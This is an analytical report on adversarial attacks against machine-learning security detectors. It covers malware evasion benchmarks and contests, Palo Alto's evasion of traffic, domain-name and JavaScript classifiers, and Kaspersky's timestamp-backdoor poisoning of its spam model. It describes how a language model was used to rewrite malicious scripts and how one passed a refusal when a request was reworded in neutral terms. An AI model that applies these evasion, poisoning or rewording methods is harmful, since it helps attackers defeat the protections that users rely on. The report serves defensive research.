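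Random changes reduced the counts further than the trained agent did in three of the four collections, so what the agent had learned about its target was of little use elsewhere. The pattern was clearer with a later tool, Adversarial Malware Generator. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), the tool's agent evaded the model it was trained against 54% of the time but evaded commercial engines on VirusTotal only about 2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random changes.

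### EMBER and MalwareRL

In 2018 Endgame released EMBER, a larger public target made up of features from 1.1 million PE files, software for extracting those features, and a trained decision-tree model. The dataset leaves out the files themselves, partly because its creators had no legal right to distribute other companies' programs. The original model caught about 93% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, which made it a much harder target than the model in gym-malware.

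Two of EMBER's creators, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, looked back on the project in *EMBER2024*, written with Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025). They had wanted to give malware research a standard benchmark like those in computer vision, and attacks on detectors were among its intended uses. By then, more than 600 publications had cited EMBER. The team sorted them by topic with the help of a language model, placing about 18% under attacks on machine learning and 36% under defence.

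Gym-malware fell out of maintenance. Bobby Filar, who co-wrote it, rebuilt it as MalwareRL, which added more ways to change files and targeted EMBER and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The project page, Filar's *Malware Bypass Research using Reinforcement Learning*, gives results only for random changes, which got 89.2% of 250 files past EMBER and 88.5% past MalConv. In the 2018 experiments, random changes evaded detection at most 23% of the time.

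MalwareRL allows longer games, of 50 changes for example, but this explains only part of the increase, because the average game against EMBER lasted 8.2 changes. The new moves probably contributed more, since several insert material from benign programs, whereas gym-malware mostly added random bytes. Filar describes the changes as non-breaking but reports no test of the altered files, so we don't know what share of them still work as malware.

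Košťál and Jureček have since attacked EMBER on a much larger scale. They ran five newer tools on tens of thousands of malicious files and kept the best result for each file. They left out gym-malware because one of the five worked in much the same way. In one collection, a later version of the EMBER model detected 18,750 of the original files but missed 98% of those after alteration. However, that model was out of date and had caught only 42% of the collection before alteration, while the EMBER2024 model, which Joyce and colleagues trained on recent files, caught 97.6%. The tools rarely evaded the newer model, and most of the ten leading antivirus engines on VirusTotal also resisted the attacks well. A high evasion rate against the old EMBER model is therefore weak evidence of how easily a current detector can be evaded.

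Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still ran, but they found that one tool had returned hundreds of files unchanged and produced identical output for thousands of different inputs. They removed these files from the final dataset. An experimenter who counted only detection verdicts might have missed the problem.

### Malware that every engine missed at first

EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, including Android apps and PDF documents as well as Windows programs. It also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines flagged these files at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged them in a rescan a month or more later. People had submitted the files to VirusTotal, and nobody had altered them for an experiment, so the set tests a detector against evasion in the wild, whatever the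 method.

Joyce and colleagues trained a detector that caught 94.5% of ordinary test malware at a false positive rate of 1%. To test it on the challenge set, they used a measure that is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over every possible detection rate. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.572 on the challenge set.

The drop is partly an effect of the test's design. Half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test, and a larger share of a detector's alarms are false when malware is rare. A fairer comparison comes from another experiment in the paper, which combined the same benign files with 2,709 samples from malware families the detector had never seen. Malware made up less than 1% of that set, and the detector scored 0.899. The challenge files are therefore harder to detect, and their newness does not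 fully explain why.

### The first contest, in 2019

Anderson also wanted outsiders to try evading detectors by hand. In August 2019 Endgame opened a public contest with MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products, and VMRay, which makes sandboxes. *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which Endgame wrote shortly before Elastic acquired the company, sets out the rules. Contestants received fifty malicious files and three open models: EMBER, MalConv, and a variant of MalConv that counts only signs that a file is malicious. They had full access to the models, so this was a white-box attack. They earned one point for each model that an altered file evaded, provided the file still worked, for a maximum of 150.

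The organisers had lowered the thresholds until every model detected all fifty files. As a result, EMBER flagged up to 5 in 1,000 benign files, and the two neural networks flagged more than half of benign files. Endgame acknowledged that no vendor could ship such models. Contestants still evaded all three, so even a detector that flags most clean software can be easy to evade.

To check that an altered file still worked, the contest server ran it in VMRay's sandbox and compared the traces it left with those of the original. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, the server at first rejected some working files and accepted some broken ones, and some contestants believed they had a perfect score until the organisers found the error. About 70 people registered, and 11 of them evaded at least one model. William Fleshman won by reaching 150 points a few hours before another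 contestant.

Contestants evaded the models by adding data to the end of a file, inserting sections from benign programs, or packing the file. These simple methods require neither a gradient nor a trained agent, although the open models would have allowed both. Among other detectors, traditional signature scanners, which look for byte patterns from known malware, still caught most of the files with data added at the end. Extra sections hid some samples from several antivirus engines, including at least one commercial machine-learning engine. MRG Effitas concluded that vendors should combine several kinds of detection, but expected this to cause more false alarms.

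Jakub Debski, chief product officer at the antivirus company ESET, also took part. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports a provisional score of 133. Debski evaded EMBER by using a modified packer and changing the file header, and he evaded the two neural networks by adding text typical of benign software. ESET pointed out that real attackers have more freedom than the contestants, since they can hide malware in a self-extracting archive whose compressed contents look like noise to a static detector. A vendor can't flag every such archive, because many legitimate installers use the same format. ESET therefore unpacks files before its model examines them.

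### Contestants build the detectors

Microsoft sponsored the 2020 contest, with the network security company CUJO AI as a partner. It began with a round for defenders. A detector qualified if it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign files, missed fewer than 10% of malicious ones, and returned a verdict within five seconds. Only two entries met the conditions, and the organisers added EMBER as a third target. Attackers could download EMBER but saw only the verdicts of the other two. If two attackers tied, the one who had sent fewer queries won.

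*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, from the Technical University of Braunschweig. It combined several different models with a defence that took earlier queries into account, and it dealt with the gap between what a static detector reads in a file and what the program does. It won because it withstood the attacking round better than the other entry.

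The runner-up came from SECRET (2020), a research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil. The group had trained its detector on EMBER's data, using only the features it thought attackers would find hard to manipulate. It also won the attacking round, by hiding each malicious program inside a new one and encoding it to look less like encrypted data. One of the three targets was the group's own model, which gave it an advantage. SECRET noted that putting many samples in the same wrapper makes them resemble one another, so a detector that looks for similar files could recognise them all.

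Ryan Reeves initially won the attacking prize, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), after taking the lead in the final hours with a surprisingly simple trick. The organisers then discovered that for the last five days a software fault had made the server accept every file as working, even those that crashed. When they corrected the scores, Reeves lost first place.

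CUJO AI also uploaded ten of the contest's files to VirusTotal. On average, 79% of engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the versions from SECRET's winning entry. When the organisers put the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, an ordinary compression program, the figure fell to 53%, which is consistent with ESET's argument about archives.

### What the 2021 detectors achieved

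Six detectors qualified in 2021, and for the first time nobody evaded every model with every file. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of SECRET won both the attacking and defending rounds. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of nearly 90,000 submissions.

The 0.2% figure is a share of all attempts, most of which failed. The top attackers still each got between 25 and 32 of the fifty files past all six detectors, so even the strongest detector eventually missed at least half of the malware against a skilled contestant. A vendor needs to know whether an attacker who keeps trying will get through, and a rate per attempt does not measure that.

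The detectors also often flagged clean software, as Kaspersky's team found when it took part as an attacker and submitted ordinary programs such as Notepad, Paint and 7-Zip. The winning detector flagged most of the clean files the team tried, though the team did not publish a rate for this informal check. All six detectors had passed the organisers' test with a false positive rate below 1%, but the team wrote on Securelist that it suspected contestants and organisers had drawn on the same EMBER data, which would have made the test files too similar to the training files. A detector that flags Notepad would be unusable in a product, and some of the models' resistance to evasion probably came from flagging too many files.

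### Kaspersky as a contestant

In the 2021 contest, Kaspersky's teams attacked only models that belonged to others. Its malware team attacked the six contestants' models, and its phishing team attacked a set that CUJO AI had built for a new track.

The malware team began with the gradient method from its article that summer. It trained a neural network on EMBER, calculated which features to change, and this time built files with those changes. The files evaded the team's own network and several models of other designs trained on the same data. But five of the six contest models still detected them, and the sixth was so weak that almost any change to a file was enough to evade it.

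Kaspersky's earlier proxy attack had succeeded under easier conditions, since its proxies used exactly the same features as the target, which had no special defences. The contestants could choose their own features, and the organisers had suggested ignoring the last sections of a file, where an attacker is most likely to add material. The contest result suggests that the gray-box attack may not work as well on a real product whose features the attacker has to guess.

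Kaspersky's team then turned to manual methods. It made each malicious file resemble a clean Windows program and exploited a quirk in how EMBER summarises sections to cancel out suspicious values. Without the behaviour check, the altered files would have earned about 180 of 300 points, enough for second place. But some of the changes were risky, and faults in the contest's system had led the team to test its files on a somewhat different system. Enough files failed the official check that Kaspersky finished sixth.

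The phishing team did much better. It had to alter ten imitation phishing pages so that each of seven models gave them a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Kaspersky's researchers encoded each page's contents, scattered the pieces through a passage from the Bible, and used a script to reassemble the page when it opened. The models processed the page's source without running the script, so their input was mostly ordinary prose. All ten pages got past all seven models.

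Three other teams also got a perfect score, but Kaspersky won because it used only 320 queries, including 70 for each complete submission. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000, even with some knowledge of the system. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the seven models were versions of one design, and each successive version limited the influence of extreme values in more features. A trick that beat the last version was therefore likely to beat the rest.

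Kaspersky's researchers averaged fewer than five queries per evasion, which few monitoring systems would pick out from normal traffic. This weakens the argument that a vendor would notice an attacker probing its cloud detector, although the models returned scores, which a commercial service might withhold. The team also considered training a proxy model, but the small query budget ruled this out because it required submitting many pages to collect the models' answers.

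Kaspersky wrote on Securelist that production systems don't rely on a page's code alone to detect phishing. It expected the contest to help make its own models less vulnerable, but named no product or specific change.

### The 2022 contest

The fourth and apparently last contest took place in 2022. Microsoft and CUJO AI ran it with two AI security companies, Adversa AI and Robust Intelligence. They dropped the malware tracks, made the phishing track harder and added a face recognition track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) says the malware tracks might return.

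CUJO AI had changed its phishing detectors in response to the 2021 attacks. Some of the new models examined the page after a browser had processed it and scripts had restored any hidden content, which stopped the encoding tricks that had worked the year before. Contestants could now send unlimited queries, and they sent more than 78,000 to the phishing models. They still found ways to evade the models, and the winner was not the contestant who had sent the most queries.

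## Palo Alto Networks' tests of traffic, domain-name and script detectors

Kaspersky and Endgame attacked detectors of Windows programs. Palo Alto Networks, an American company best known for its firewalls, has tested detectors that examine web traffic, domain names and the scripts in web pages. An attacker can alter these more freely than a Windows program, which a careless change can easily break.

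### How malware reaches its operator

After infecting a machine, most malware contacts a server its operator controls to collect commands or deliver stolen data. Much of this command-and-control traffic uses HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web browsing, to blend in. Every HTTP request begins with a header, which contains an address and named fields, such as the type of browser and whether a stored copy of the page is acceptable. A traffic detector can score the header without access to the malware.

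Attackers can drop or change almost any field in a command-and-control header because they wrote both the malware that sends it and the server that reads it. They have less freedom with a PE file, which Windows must still be able to load.

The malware also needs the server's address. Defenders can block a fixed address, so many malware families use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a fresh list of domain names from a seed such as the date. The operator runs the same algorithm to get the same list and registers a few of the names. According to Splunk's *Machine Learning in Security*, the first versions of the Conficker worm generated 250 names a day in 2008, and a later version generated 50,000. Defenders would have to block all of them, because the malware can reach its server through any name the operator has registered.

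MITRE's *Dynamic Resolution* lists malware that uses domain generation algorithms (DGAs), including ShadowPad, which generates domain names based on the day of the month, and POSHSPY, which builds them from a word list. Random-looking names are fairly easy to tell from ordinary ones, but names made of dictionary words are harder. Vendors train models to recognise both kinds from their spelling.

### Removing fields from a header

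Palo Alto Networks' security AI research team tested a traffic detector and a domain-name detector in 2020. The earliest account is keithmanville's *added palo alto case-studies* (2020), an addition to the catalogue that became ATLAS.

For the traffic test, the team attacked a stand-in for the company's production model. They built it from a published design for a neural network that recognises malicious web addresses, and trained it on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious headers. Its training data and performance were similar to the production model's. The stand-in detected about 99% of malicious headers. Its false positive rate was about 0.01%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day on a network that sends ten million harmless web requests daily. That rate is ten times the one in Kaspersky's experiment.

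The stand-in model classified headers from known command-and-control traffic as malicious with more than 99% confidence. The researchers removed fields that this traffic typically doesn't need, such as caching instructions, then queried the model and adjusted the headers until it classified them as benign, with more than 80% confidence.

The account doesn't explain why the missing fields mattered so much. The model may have learned the combination of fields that certain malware tends to send, and so failed to recognize an incomplete set. The attack worked by removing fields, and a monotonic model protects only against additions.

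Both percentages measure the model's confidence, not how often the attack succeeded. keithmanville doesn't say how many headers the team altered, what share got past the detector, or whether the team ran any malware with the shortened headers. The malware would probably have worked, since the attacker's server can ignore missing fields.

Another project, *DeepRed*, had a smaller effect. It altered individual packets while still following internet protocols, and lowered the detection rates of several research models by up to 20%.

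### Inserting a string into a domain name

The domain test targeted a convolutional neural network that detects short runs of characters anywhere in a domain name. Other researchers had published the model in 2018, and its code was public. The Palo Alto team ran it on about 50 million names from 64 DGA families. Even before any attack, it recognised more than 70% of the names in only 16 families and missed at least 30% in each of the other 48.

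The team then altered the names from those 16 families by inserting the same string once into each name, and the detection rate fell below 25% for every family. keithmanville doesn't identify the string. An attacker could use the altered names by adding the insertion to both copies of the algorithm, provided nobody else had registered the names.

The account also claims that the technique can evade almost all DGA detectors, but it gives figures for only one, which was already weak. It also reports no false positive rate. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez consider a rate below 0.1% necessary in practice. Their paper, *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense*, found that academic studies rarely enforce or report such a limit.

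Their review of 32 studies does support the broader point that small changes are often enough to evade detection. One tool, CharBot, replaces two random characters in a legitimate domain name. It evaded detectors about as well as complex neural networks that generate names from scratch. In one study, about 80% of CharBot's names still got through when the detector was given further information about each domain.

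Criminals seem to have had a similar idea. Unit 42, Palo Alto's threat research group, found 178 domains with names made of dictionary words with letters missing. One actor had registered 444,898 other domains to redirect visitors to these 178. Unit 42 thought the misspellings were meant to evade detection, but inferred this only from the names.

Palo Alto's DNS security service checks more than the spelling of domain names. Unit 42 describes a detector in the service that profiles DNS requests, which computers send to translate domain names into numerical addresses. It picked out 170 suspicious domains in May 2024. A detector of this kind, which the 2020 test did not include, might still notice an altered domain, because inserting a string into its name doesn't change when or how often infected machines request it.

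### Which detectors ATLAS names as targets

MITRE's target label for the domain test misleadingly names a Palo Alto detection module. The researchers attacked a public model, and neither MITRE's account nor keithmanville's original text indicates that Palo Alto used that model in a product. The original text has no target label.

MITRE lists the target of the traffic test as "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system" and describes the stand-in model as a proxy for it. Unlike Kaspersky's team, Palo Alto's did not report trying its proxy attack on a separate target, so there is no evidence that the shortened headers would have evaded the production model.

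AVID copied the label for the domain test and filed the case under deployment, as it did with Kaspersky's. Readers of these databases could easily conclude that Palo Alto had evaded two of its own products, but the published results cover neither product. The original text recommends the domain technique for testing commercial detectors before release. Palo Alto may have used it that way, but the case study contains no results from such a test.

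### Training a detector on altered Empire traffic

Three years later, Palo Alto described a way to make a traffic detector harder to evade. *Conducting Robust Learning for Empire Command and Control Detection* (Feng, Navarrete and colleagues, 2023) deals with Empire, a toolkit that penetration testers use to control computers they have broken into. Criminals also use it, including in ransomware attacks.

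Empire's users control what its traffic looks like by writing a settings file, called a profile, that sets the addresses in the requests, the header fields and the data encoding. A new profile can give the same attack completely different headers, so a signature written for the old ones no longer matches. Attackers can also test profiles on a detector in private until one gets through.

The researchers decided to generate such profiles themselves. As Unit 42 describes it, the process has four steps:

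1. A fuzzer, which is a program that produces many variants of an input, puts random values into some fields of a known profile.
2. Empire runs with the new profile, and the system records the traffic between a test machine and a server.
3. A quality check accepts the profile only if it makes Empire execute different parts of its code from earlier profiles.
4. Once enough new profiles have accumulated, the detector, a convolutional neural network, trains again on their traffic together with the original data.

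During training, the model's errors on the altered traffic count for more than its other errors.

This method has an advantage over changing numbers in a feature list because Empire itself produces the altered traffic, so every example comes from a working connection.

The quality check is less convincing. Two profiles can run the same code and still produce different headers, for instance if they differ only in the text of an address. The check would discard the second profile, although a detector might catch the first and miss the second.

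The variants are also random. Unit 42 calls them adversarial but doesn't mention checking whether any of them got past the detector before retraining. Kaspersky's network remained easy to fool after training on random additions. Random variation may work better here because a profile has far fewer settings than a PE file has features, but this would need to be tested.

Unit 42 published no such test. It calls the system "extremely effective" and claims that retraining guarantees a good detection rate on altered traffic, but gives no detection or false positive rates from before or after retraining. Giving some training examples more weight helps a model fit those examples, but can't guarantee that it will detect a profile the fuzzer never produced. In the article, Unit 42 names several products that protect customers against Empire but doesn't say whether any of them uses this model.

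### Padding scripts with harmless code

Palo Alto's work on scripts comes closer to a test of its own detectors. Web pages contain JavaScript, code that the browser runs when someone opens the page, and a static detector can judge a script from its text. But both criminals and honest developers obfuscate their scripts, making the code hard to read. Palo Alto Networks' *Engineers at Work* describes a labelled sample of about 200,000 scripts in which over 75% of the malicious scripts were obfuscated, compared with under 20% of the benign ones. A model could therefore learn to detect obfuscation instead of malice. It would then raise many false alarms and miss malicious scripts that weren't obfuscated.

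In 2021, Unit 42's *The Innocent Until Proven Guilty Learning Framework Helps Overcome Benign Append Attacks* described tests of JavaScript classifiers that the company had built itself and that were more than 99% accurate on ordinary test data. Adding 10,000 characters of random benign content to malicious scripts changed the verdict from malicious to benign more than half the time, and the attack required no knowledge of the model. Criminals already do much the same when they hide a few lines of malicious code in a large, popular JavaScript library. The article doesn't specify whether the classifiers were used in a product.

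The researchers blamed the way the models had learned. An ordinary classifier looks for signs of both classes, so enough signs of harmless code can outweigh the malicious part, even though harmless code at one end of a file doesn't make the other end safe. The team's alternative, Innocent Until Proven Guilty (IUPG), learns a set of prototypes, each representing a typical malicious pattern. The network turns every script into a point in an abstract space. Training pulls malicious scripts towards the nearest prototype and pushes benign scripts away from all of them. The detector flags a script only if its point lies close enough to a prototype.

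In simulated padding attacks, models that used this method changed their verdict up to ten times less often than a conventional model, though padding still worked sometimes. Palo Alto's deployed IUPG models detected over 130,000 malicious scripts between mid-April and mid-May. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of those the older models would have missed.

### Rewriting scripts with a language model

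Padding leaves the malicious code unchanged. Palo Alto's researchers instead had a large language model rewrite the code, in a study covered by The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (December 2024). According to Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, such models are poor at creating malware from scratch but good at rewriting existing malware.

The researchers wrote a set of instructions for cosmetic changes, such as renaming variables or removing blank space. Their program then worked through the set in rounds:

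1. The language model applies each remaining instruction separately to the current script.
2. A behaviour analysis tool simulates the results and discards any script whose actions or network activity differ from the original's.
3. The company's detector scores the scripts that are left.
4. The program keeps the script with the largest drop in its score, crosses off the instruction that produced it, and starts the next round.

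With five instructions, this takes at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 rewrites per script. Unit 42 tested the attack on one of the company's own deep-learning models, outside the product. It mentions an IUPG model and a phishing detector called PhishingJS as examples of suitable targets, but doesn't attribute the main result to either. It also doesn't say whether customers were using the version it attacked.

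The method changed the model's verdict to benign 88% of the time on a few hundred malicious scripts. One example, a password-stealing script, shows how the score fell.

| Version of the script | Phishing score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.9999998 |
| After one rewrite | 0.998 |
| After two rewrites | about 0.91 |
| After three rewrites | 0.008 |

The program needs the scores to choose its next step, but outsiders may see only the verdict, which did not change until the third rewrite. They might still succeed by choosing rewrites at random, since random changes in the gym-malware tests evaded the detector nearly as often as the trained agent's did. Unit 42 reports no comparison with rewrites in random order, so it is unclear how much of the 88% came from the search and how much from the rewriting itself.

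This result is stronger than those of Kaspersky's 2021 attack and gym-malware because the program checked every rewrite's behaviour before scoring it. The checking tool simulates several paths through a script and lists what the script might do, so it could still miss a difference that appears only in a real browser.

The researchers also uploaded the example to VirusTotal. Thirteen vendors had flagged the original, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. Unit 42 also reports significant reductions in detections for its other scripts but gives no average. As with gym-malware, the VirusTotal counts don't show how many machine-learning detectors the changes fooled.

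Attackers have long had free tools that obfuscate JavaScript automatically, but those tools change code in predictable ways that defenders can recognise. The language model's output looked more like code a person had written, and its entropy, a measure of the text's randomness, was much closer to that of the original scripts. A detector that relied heavily on signs of obfuscation would find fewer of them in this output.

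### What retraining on the rewritten scripts achieved

The researchers next used the rewriting program to generate 10,000 versions of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, added them to the detector's training data, and retrained it. These are apparently the 10,000 variants in The Hacker News' headline, but the 88% comes from the much smaller attack experiment.

The retrained model's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. Splitting the data by date was a good choice because it tested the model on scripts newer than any of the originals used to make the rewritten samples, as would happen in use. Unit 42 suggests that training on many versions of the same code made the model less sensitive to superficial changes.

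The size of the gain is hard to judge because Unit 42 gives no starting rate and doesn't specify whether it means a relative increase of 10% or an increase of ten percentage points. If the old model had caught 60% of the newer scripts, the new one would catch 66% on the first reading and 70% on the second. Unit 42 also gives no false positive rate, so some of the gain could have come from the model flagging more scripts overall, including harmless ones. The article doesn't compare the new model with one retrained on 10,000 scripts from an ordinary obfuscation tool, which would have shown whether the language model was necessary.

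The researchers did not report attacking the retrained model. It performs better on real scripts, which is useful to customers, but the program that beat the old model 88% of the time might do nearly as well against the new one.

Even so, the study led to a change in a product, which Kaspersky's 2021 attack is not known to have done. Palo Alto retrained a detector on tens of thousands of rewritten samples and added it to Advanced URL Filtering, its service for blocking dangerous web pages. In November 2024 the detector caught phishing scripts that nobody had yet submitted to VirusTotal. One closely resembled a script from May 2022 but had an added function that sent stolen passwords through the messaging service Telegram.

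### Scripts that do not exist until the page opens

In a later study, Unit 42 researchers built a demonstration page that reached the browser with prompts for a commercial language model in place of phishing code. The page sent the prompts to the model, then assembled and ran the pieces of code that came back. This produced a working imitation of a login page, based on a real phishing campaign, with different code on every visit. The model refused an open request for code to steal passwords but complied when the researchers described the same function in neutral terms.

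This defeats a static script detector because the malicious script doesn't exist when the detector examines the page, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a version that scores low. Retraining on rewritten scripts wouldn't help unless the detector could examine the code after the browser had received it. Unit 42 recommends watching what a page does as it runs, both in the customer's browser and in a sandbox. It reports no detection rates for this defence or for its existing classifiers. Assembling code at runtime is already common, though usually without a language model, and the company finds it in 36% of the malicious pages it detects each day.

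In August 2026 Unit 42 reported how often malware involving AI reaches customers. It had collected 405 samples, ranging from code written by language models to programs that consult a model as they run. Only 12 had appeared on computers with the company's endpoint protection. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Unit 42 concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection" because it affects how the code is written and not how it runs.

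That argument is reasonable for detectors that monitor behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the static model that the company's researchers had evaded in 2024 by changing only how scripts were written. The count could also miss scripts that a language model has rewritten to look ordinary, because they may show no sign of AI and could reach customers without being added to a collection of AI malware.

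## Kaspersky's poisoning of its own anti-spam model

Besides evasion, Kaspersky's researchers have tried poisoning DeepQuarantine, a neural network in the company's spam filter. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published around the end of 2021, describes the attack. The researchers worked outside the product, adding fake records to samples of the model's training data and training new versions on them. They did not report sending any spam through the live system.

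### How DeepQuarantine works

A spam filter often lets the first messages of a new campaign into people's inboxes and catches later ones once the vendor has updated its rules. DeepQuarantine holds back suspicious mail to give the vendor time to update the rules.

*DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes how DeepQuarantine handles messages that have passed the ordinary filters. The customer's mail software sends a message's headers to Kaspersky's cloud, where DeepQuarantine estimates the probability that the message is spam. If the probability is above the threshold, the software puts the message in a quarantine folder on the customer's machine. At the end of the holding period, the filters scan the message again and deliver it unless it now matches a rule.

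The model receives a message's Message-Id (a unique identifier that the sender's mail program generates), the name of that program, and the order of the headers, but not the message's text. Every mail program writes its headers in its own way, and spammers who forge them often make mistakes. For example, the Message-Id in a fake PayPal message that Securelist shows lacked a domain name.

Benkovich and his co-authors trained the model on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million more, about 40% of them spam. At the threshold they chose, precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) was 99.8% and recall (the detection rate) was 82.3%. In a four-week trial on real mail, DeepQuarantine detected up to 30% of the spam that the other filters had missed.

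The same three researchers and a colleague, Andrej But, patented the approach in *Method for recognizing a message as spam through anti-spam quarantine* (2021). Kaspersky's Linux mail server product includes a quarantine of this kind, which temporarily holds messages whose scan results are not yet final, according to the help page *Anti-Spam Quarantine* (2023).

### How spam becomes training data

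Kaspersky retrains the model frequently because spam keeps changing, and it collects the training data automatically. After scanning a message, the customer's spam filter sends the headers and the filter's verdict to Kaspersky if the customer has agreed to this. The headers become a training example, labeled with the verdict.

Anyone can add examples to this collection by e-mailing Kaspersky's customers, and the sender can also determine the label. The spam filter classifies the whole message, while DeepQuarantine learns only from the headers. If a message combines a known phishing link with headers imitating those of a respectable company, it enters the training data as an example of spam with that company's headers. A search for wrongly labelled examples would not find it, because the message really was spam.

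Securelist considered evasion a smaller danger than poisoning because outsiders can't interact with DeepQuarantine directly. That may be too confident, since a spammer with a mailbox at one of Kaspersky's customers could see which test messages arrived late. But each evasive message gets past the filter only once, whereas a poisoned model could affect a company's mail to every Kaspersky customer.

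### The rival company

In the scenario the researchers simulated, the attacker wants all e-mail from one of his employer's competitors to land in quarantine. He finds out what the competitor's headers look like, sends Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with similar headers, and waits for the next version of the model.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described the same motive, using the example of a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client. The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a public filter that learns from the words in messages. A well-informed attacker could keep a chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time by sending spam that contained the same words. A cruder attack, which filled spam with whole dictionaries, made the filter useless when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages.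 The attacker in the paper could write any text but had little control over headers, which Kaspersky's attack relies on entirely.

Real spammers have tried to poison filters too, usually to get spam delivered. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He also found an underground advertisement about using Google's systems against a competitor.

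According to Securelist, a successful attack on DeepQuarantine could cut off email between the victim and Kaspersky's customers. Under the published design, the damage would probably be milder, because DeepQuarantine delays mail and the filters release a legitimate message after the second scan if no new rule matches it. The attack could still block mail permanently if Kaspersky's analysts saw the flood of spam and wrote a rule against the imitated headers, but the researchers didn't test this. Even a delay could hurt a business if its offers arrived after a deadline.

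### Three ways to poison the model

The researchers added imitation headers, labelled as spam, to clean training data and to the data they used for testing. Securelist gives the shares as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%" but discusses results at 1% and 5%, so the list should probably read 0.1, 1, 5 and 10%. After training each version of the model, the team gave it headers from the victim's real e-mails and recorded its confidence score for quarantining them.

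In the first experiment, the imitation headers had the victim's domain name, mail program and header order, with a random identifier of the right length. Once they made up more than about 5% of the training data, the model became strongly biased towards quarantining the victim's mail. That is about 5 million messages in a training set of 100 million, and according to Securelist, Kaspersky's monitoring should detect that many.

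The second experiment used a backdoor, a marker that the attacker plants in the training data so that the model makes the wrong decision only when the marker appears. Some mail programs write the time of sending into the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the imitation headers a timestamp matching the day on which Kaspersky would release the new model. The victim's real mail would carry the same date that day, and the model would quarantine it. A share of 0.1%, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was enough to shift the model towards quarantining that mail. The first experiment used 50 times as many messages. The team tried no smaller share, so an attacker might need even fewer than 100,000.

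An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so in the third experiment the researchers moved the timestamp one year ahead. This time, no test showed any sign of the poisoning.

| Timestamp in the imitation headers | Share that affected the victim's current mail | Messages, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | above about 5% | more than 5 million |
| Release date | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| One year after release | no effect at any share tested | – |

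The timestamp probably helps because no legitimate training message carries a future date, so no training data contradicts the poison. In the first experiment, the fake headers had to outweigh the victim's ordinary mail, which was also in the training data and labelled as legitimate. The third experiment supports this explanation, since even large amounts of poison with the wrong date did not make the model classify the victim's current mail as spam.

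To see what the model relied on, the researchers hid one part of the headers at a time and measured how much the model's confidence changed. With 0.1% of release-date poison, it still relied mainly on the start of the domain name, the mail program and the header order. At 1%, it relied mostly on the timestamp and began to quarantine mail from other companies whose identifiers also started with a timestamp. More poison therefore made the attack less precise, which would also make it easier to notice.

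It is unclear how many messages a real attacker would need to send. Kaspersky receives data only from customers who have agreed to share it, and if it trains on only a sample of that data, the attacker must send more. If the sample were one message in ten, getting 100,000 messages into the training data would take a million.

The delayed attack would also be hard to sustain, because Kaspersky retrains the model often and would normally replace the version with the backdoor long before the year was up. The attacker would have to keep sending spam, or hope that Kaspersky kept the old examples in its training data. Securelist also doesn't report giving the model mail dated a year ahead, so the experiment shows that the tests could not detect the poison, but not that the backdoor would have worked.

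Securelist concludes that attackers "do not need to be data scientists", because they only have to send e-mail. But they do need to know which headers the model uses and where its training data comes from. The 2020 paper had already listed the headers. Securelist now advises extreme care in disclosing such details.

### Why the release test would have passed the model

Precision and recall barely changed in the first two experiments, even though the poisoned model misclassified the victim's email. The model would have passed a release test based on those two metrics, and Kaspersky could have shipped it.

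The published figures for DeepQuarantine show how little a targeted poisoning attack can change a model's overall precision and recall. Of the 40 million test messages, about 16 million were spam. The model had a recall of 82.3% and a precision of 99.8%, so it flagged about 13.17 million spam messages and about 26,000 legitimate ones. Suppose the victim had sent 2,400 of the 24 million legitimate messages, or one in 10,000, and the poisoned model flagged all of them. False alarms would rise to about 29,000, and precision would fall from 99.80% to 99.78%. Recall would not change, because it is measured only on spam.

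The problem is worse because the test data is poisoned too, since it comes from the same stream of customers' mail as the training data. The attacker's messages in it are labeled "spam", so when the poisoned model flags them, each one counts as a success. If the example included 40,000 of them, or 0.1%, recall would rise very slightly.

Kaspersky's team considered the three precautions against poisoning that Bursztein had recommended. The first is to prevent a small group of senders from supplying much of the training data, but an attacker can get around this by sending the spam through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The second is to test every new version of the model on a fixed set of messages with known answers, but the set goes out of date as e-mail changes. It would also have to include mail from the victim, and the vendor doesn't know who that will be. The team preferred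 the third, which is to compare each new version with the previous one.

### Comparing the scores of two versions

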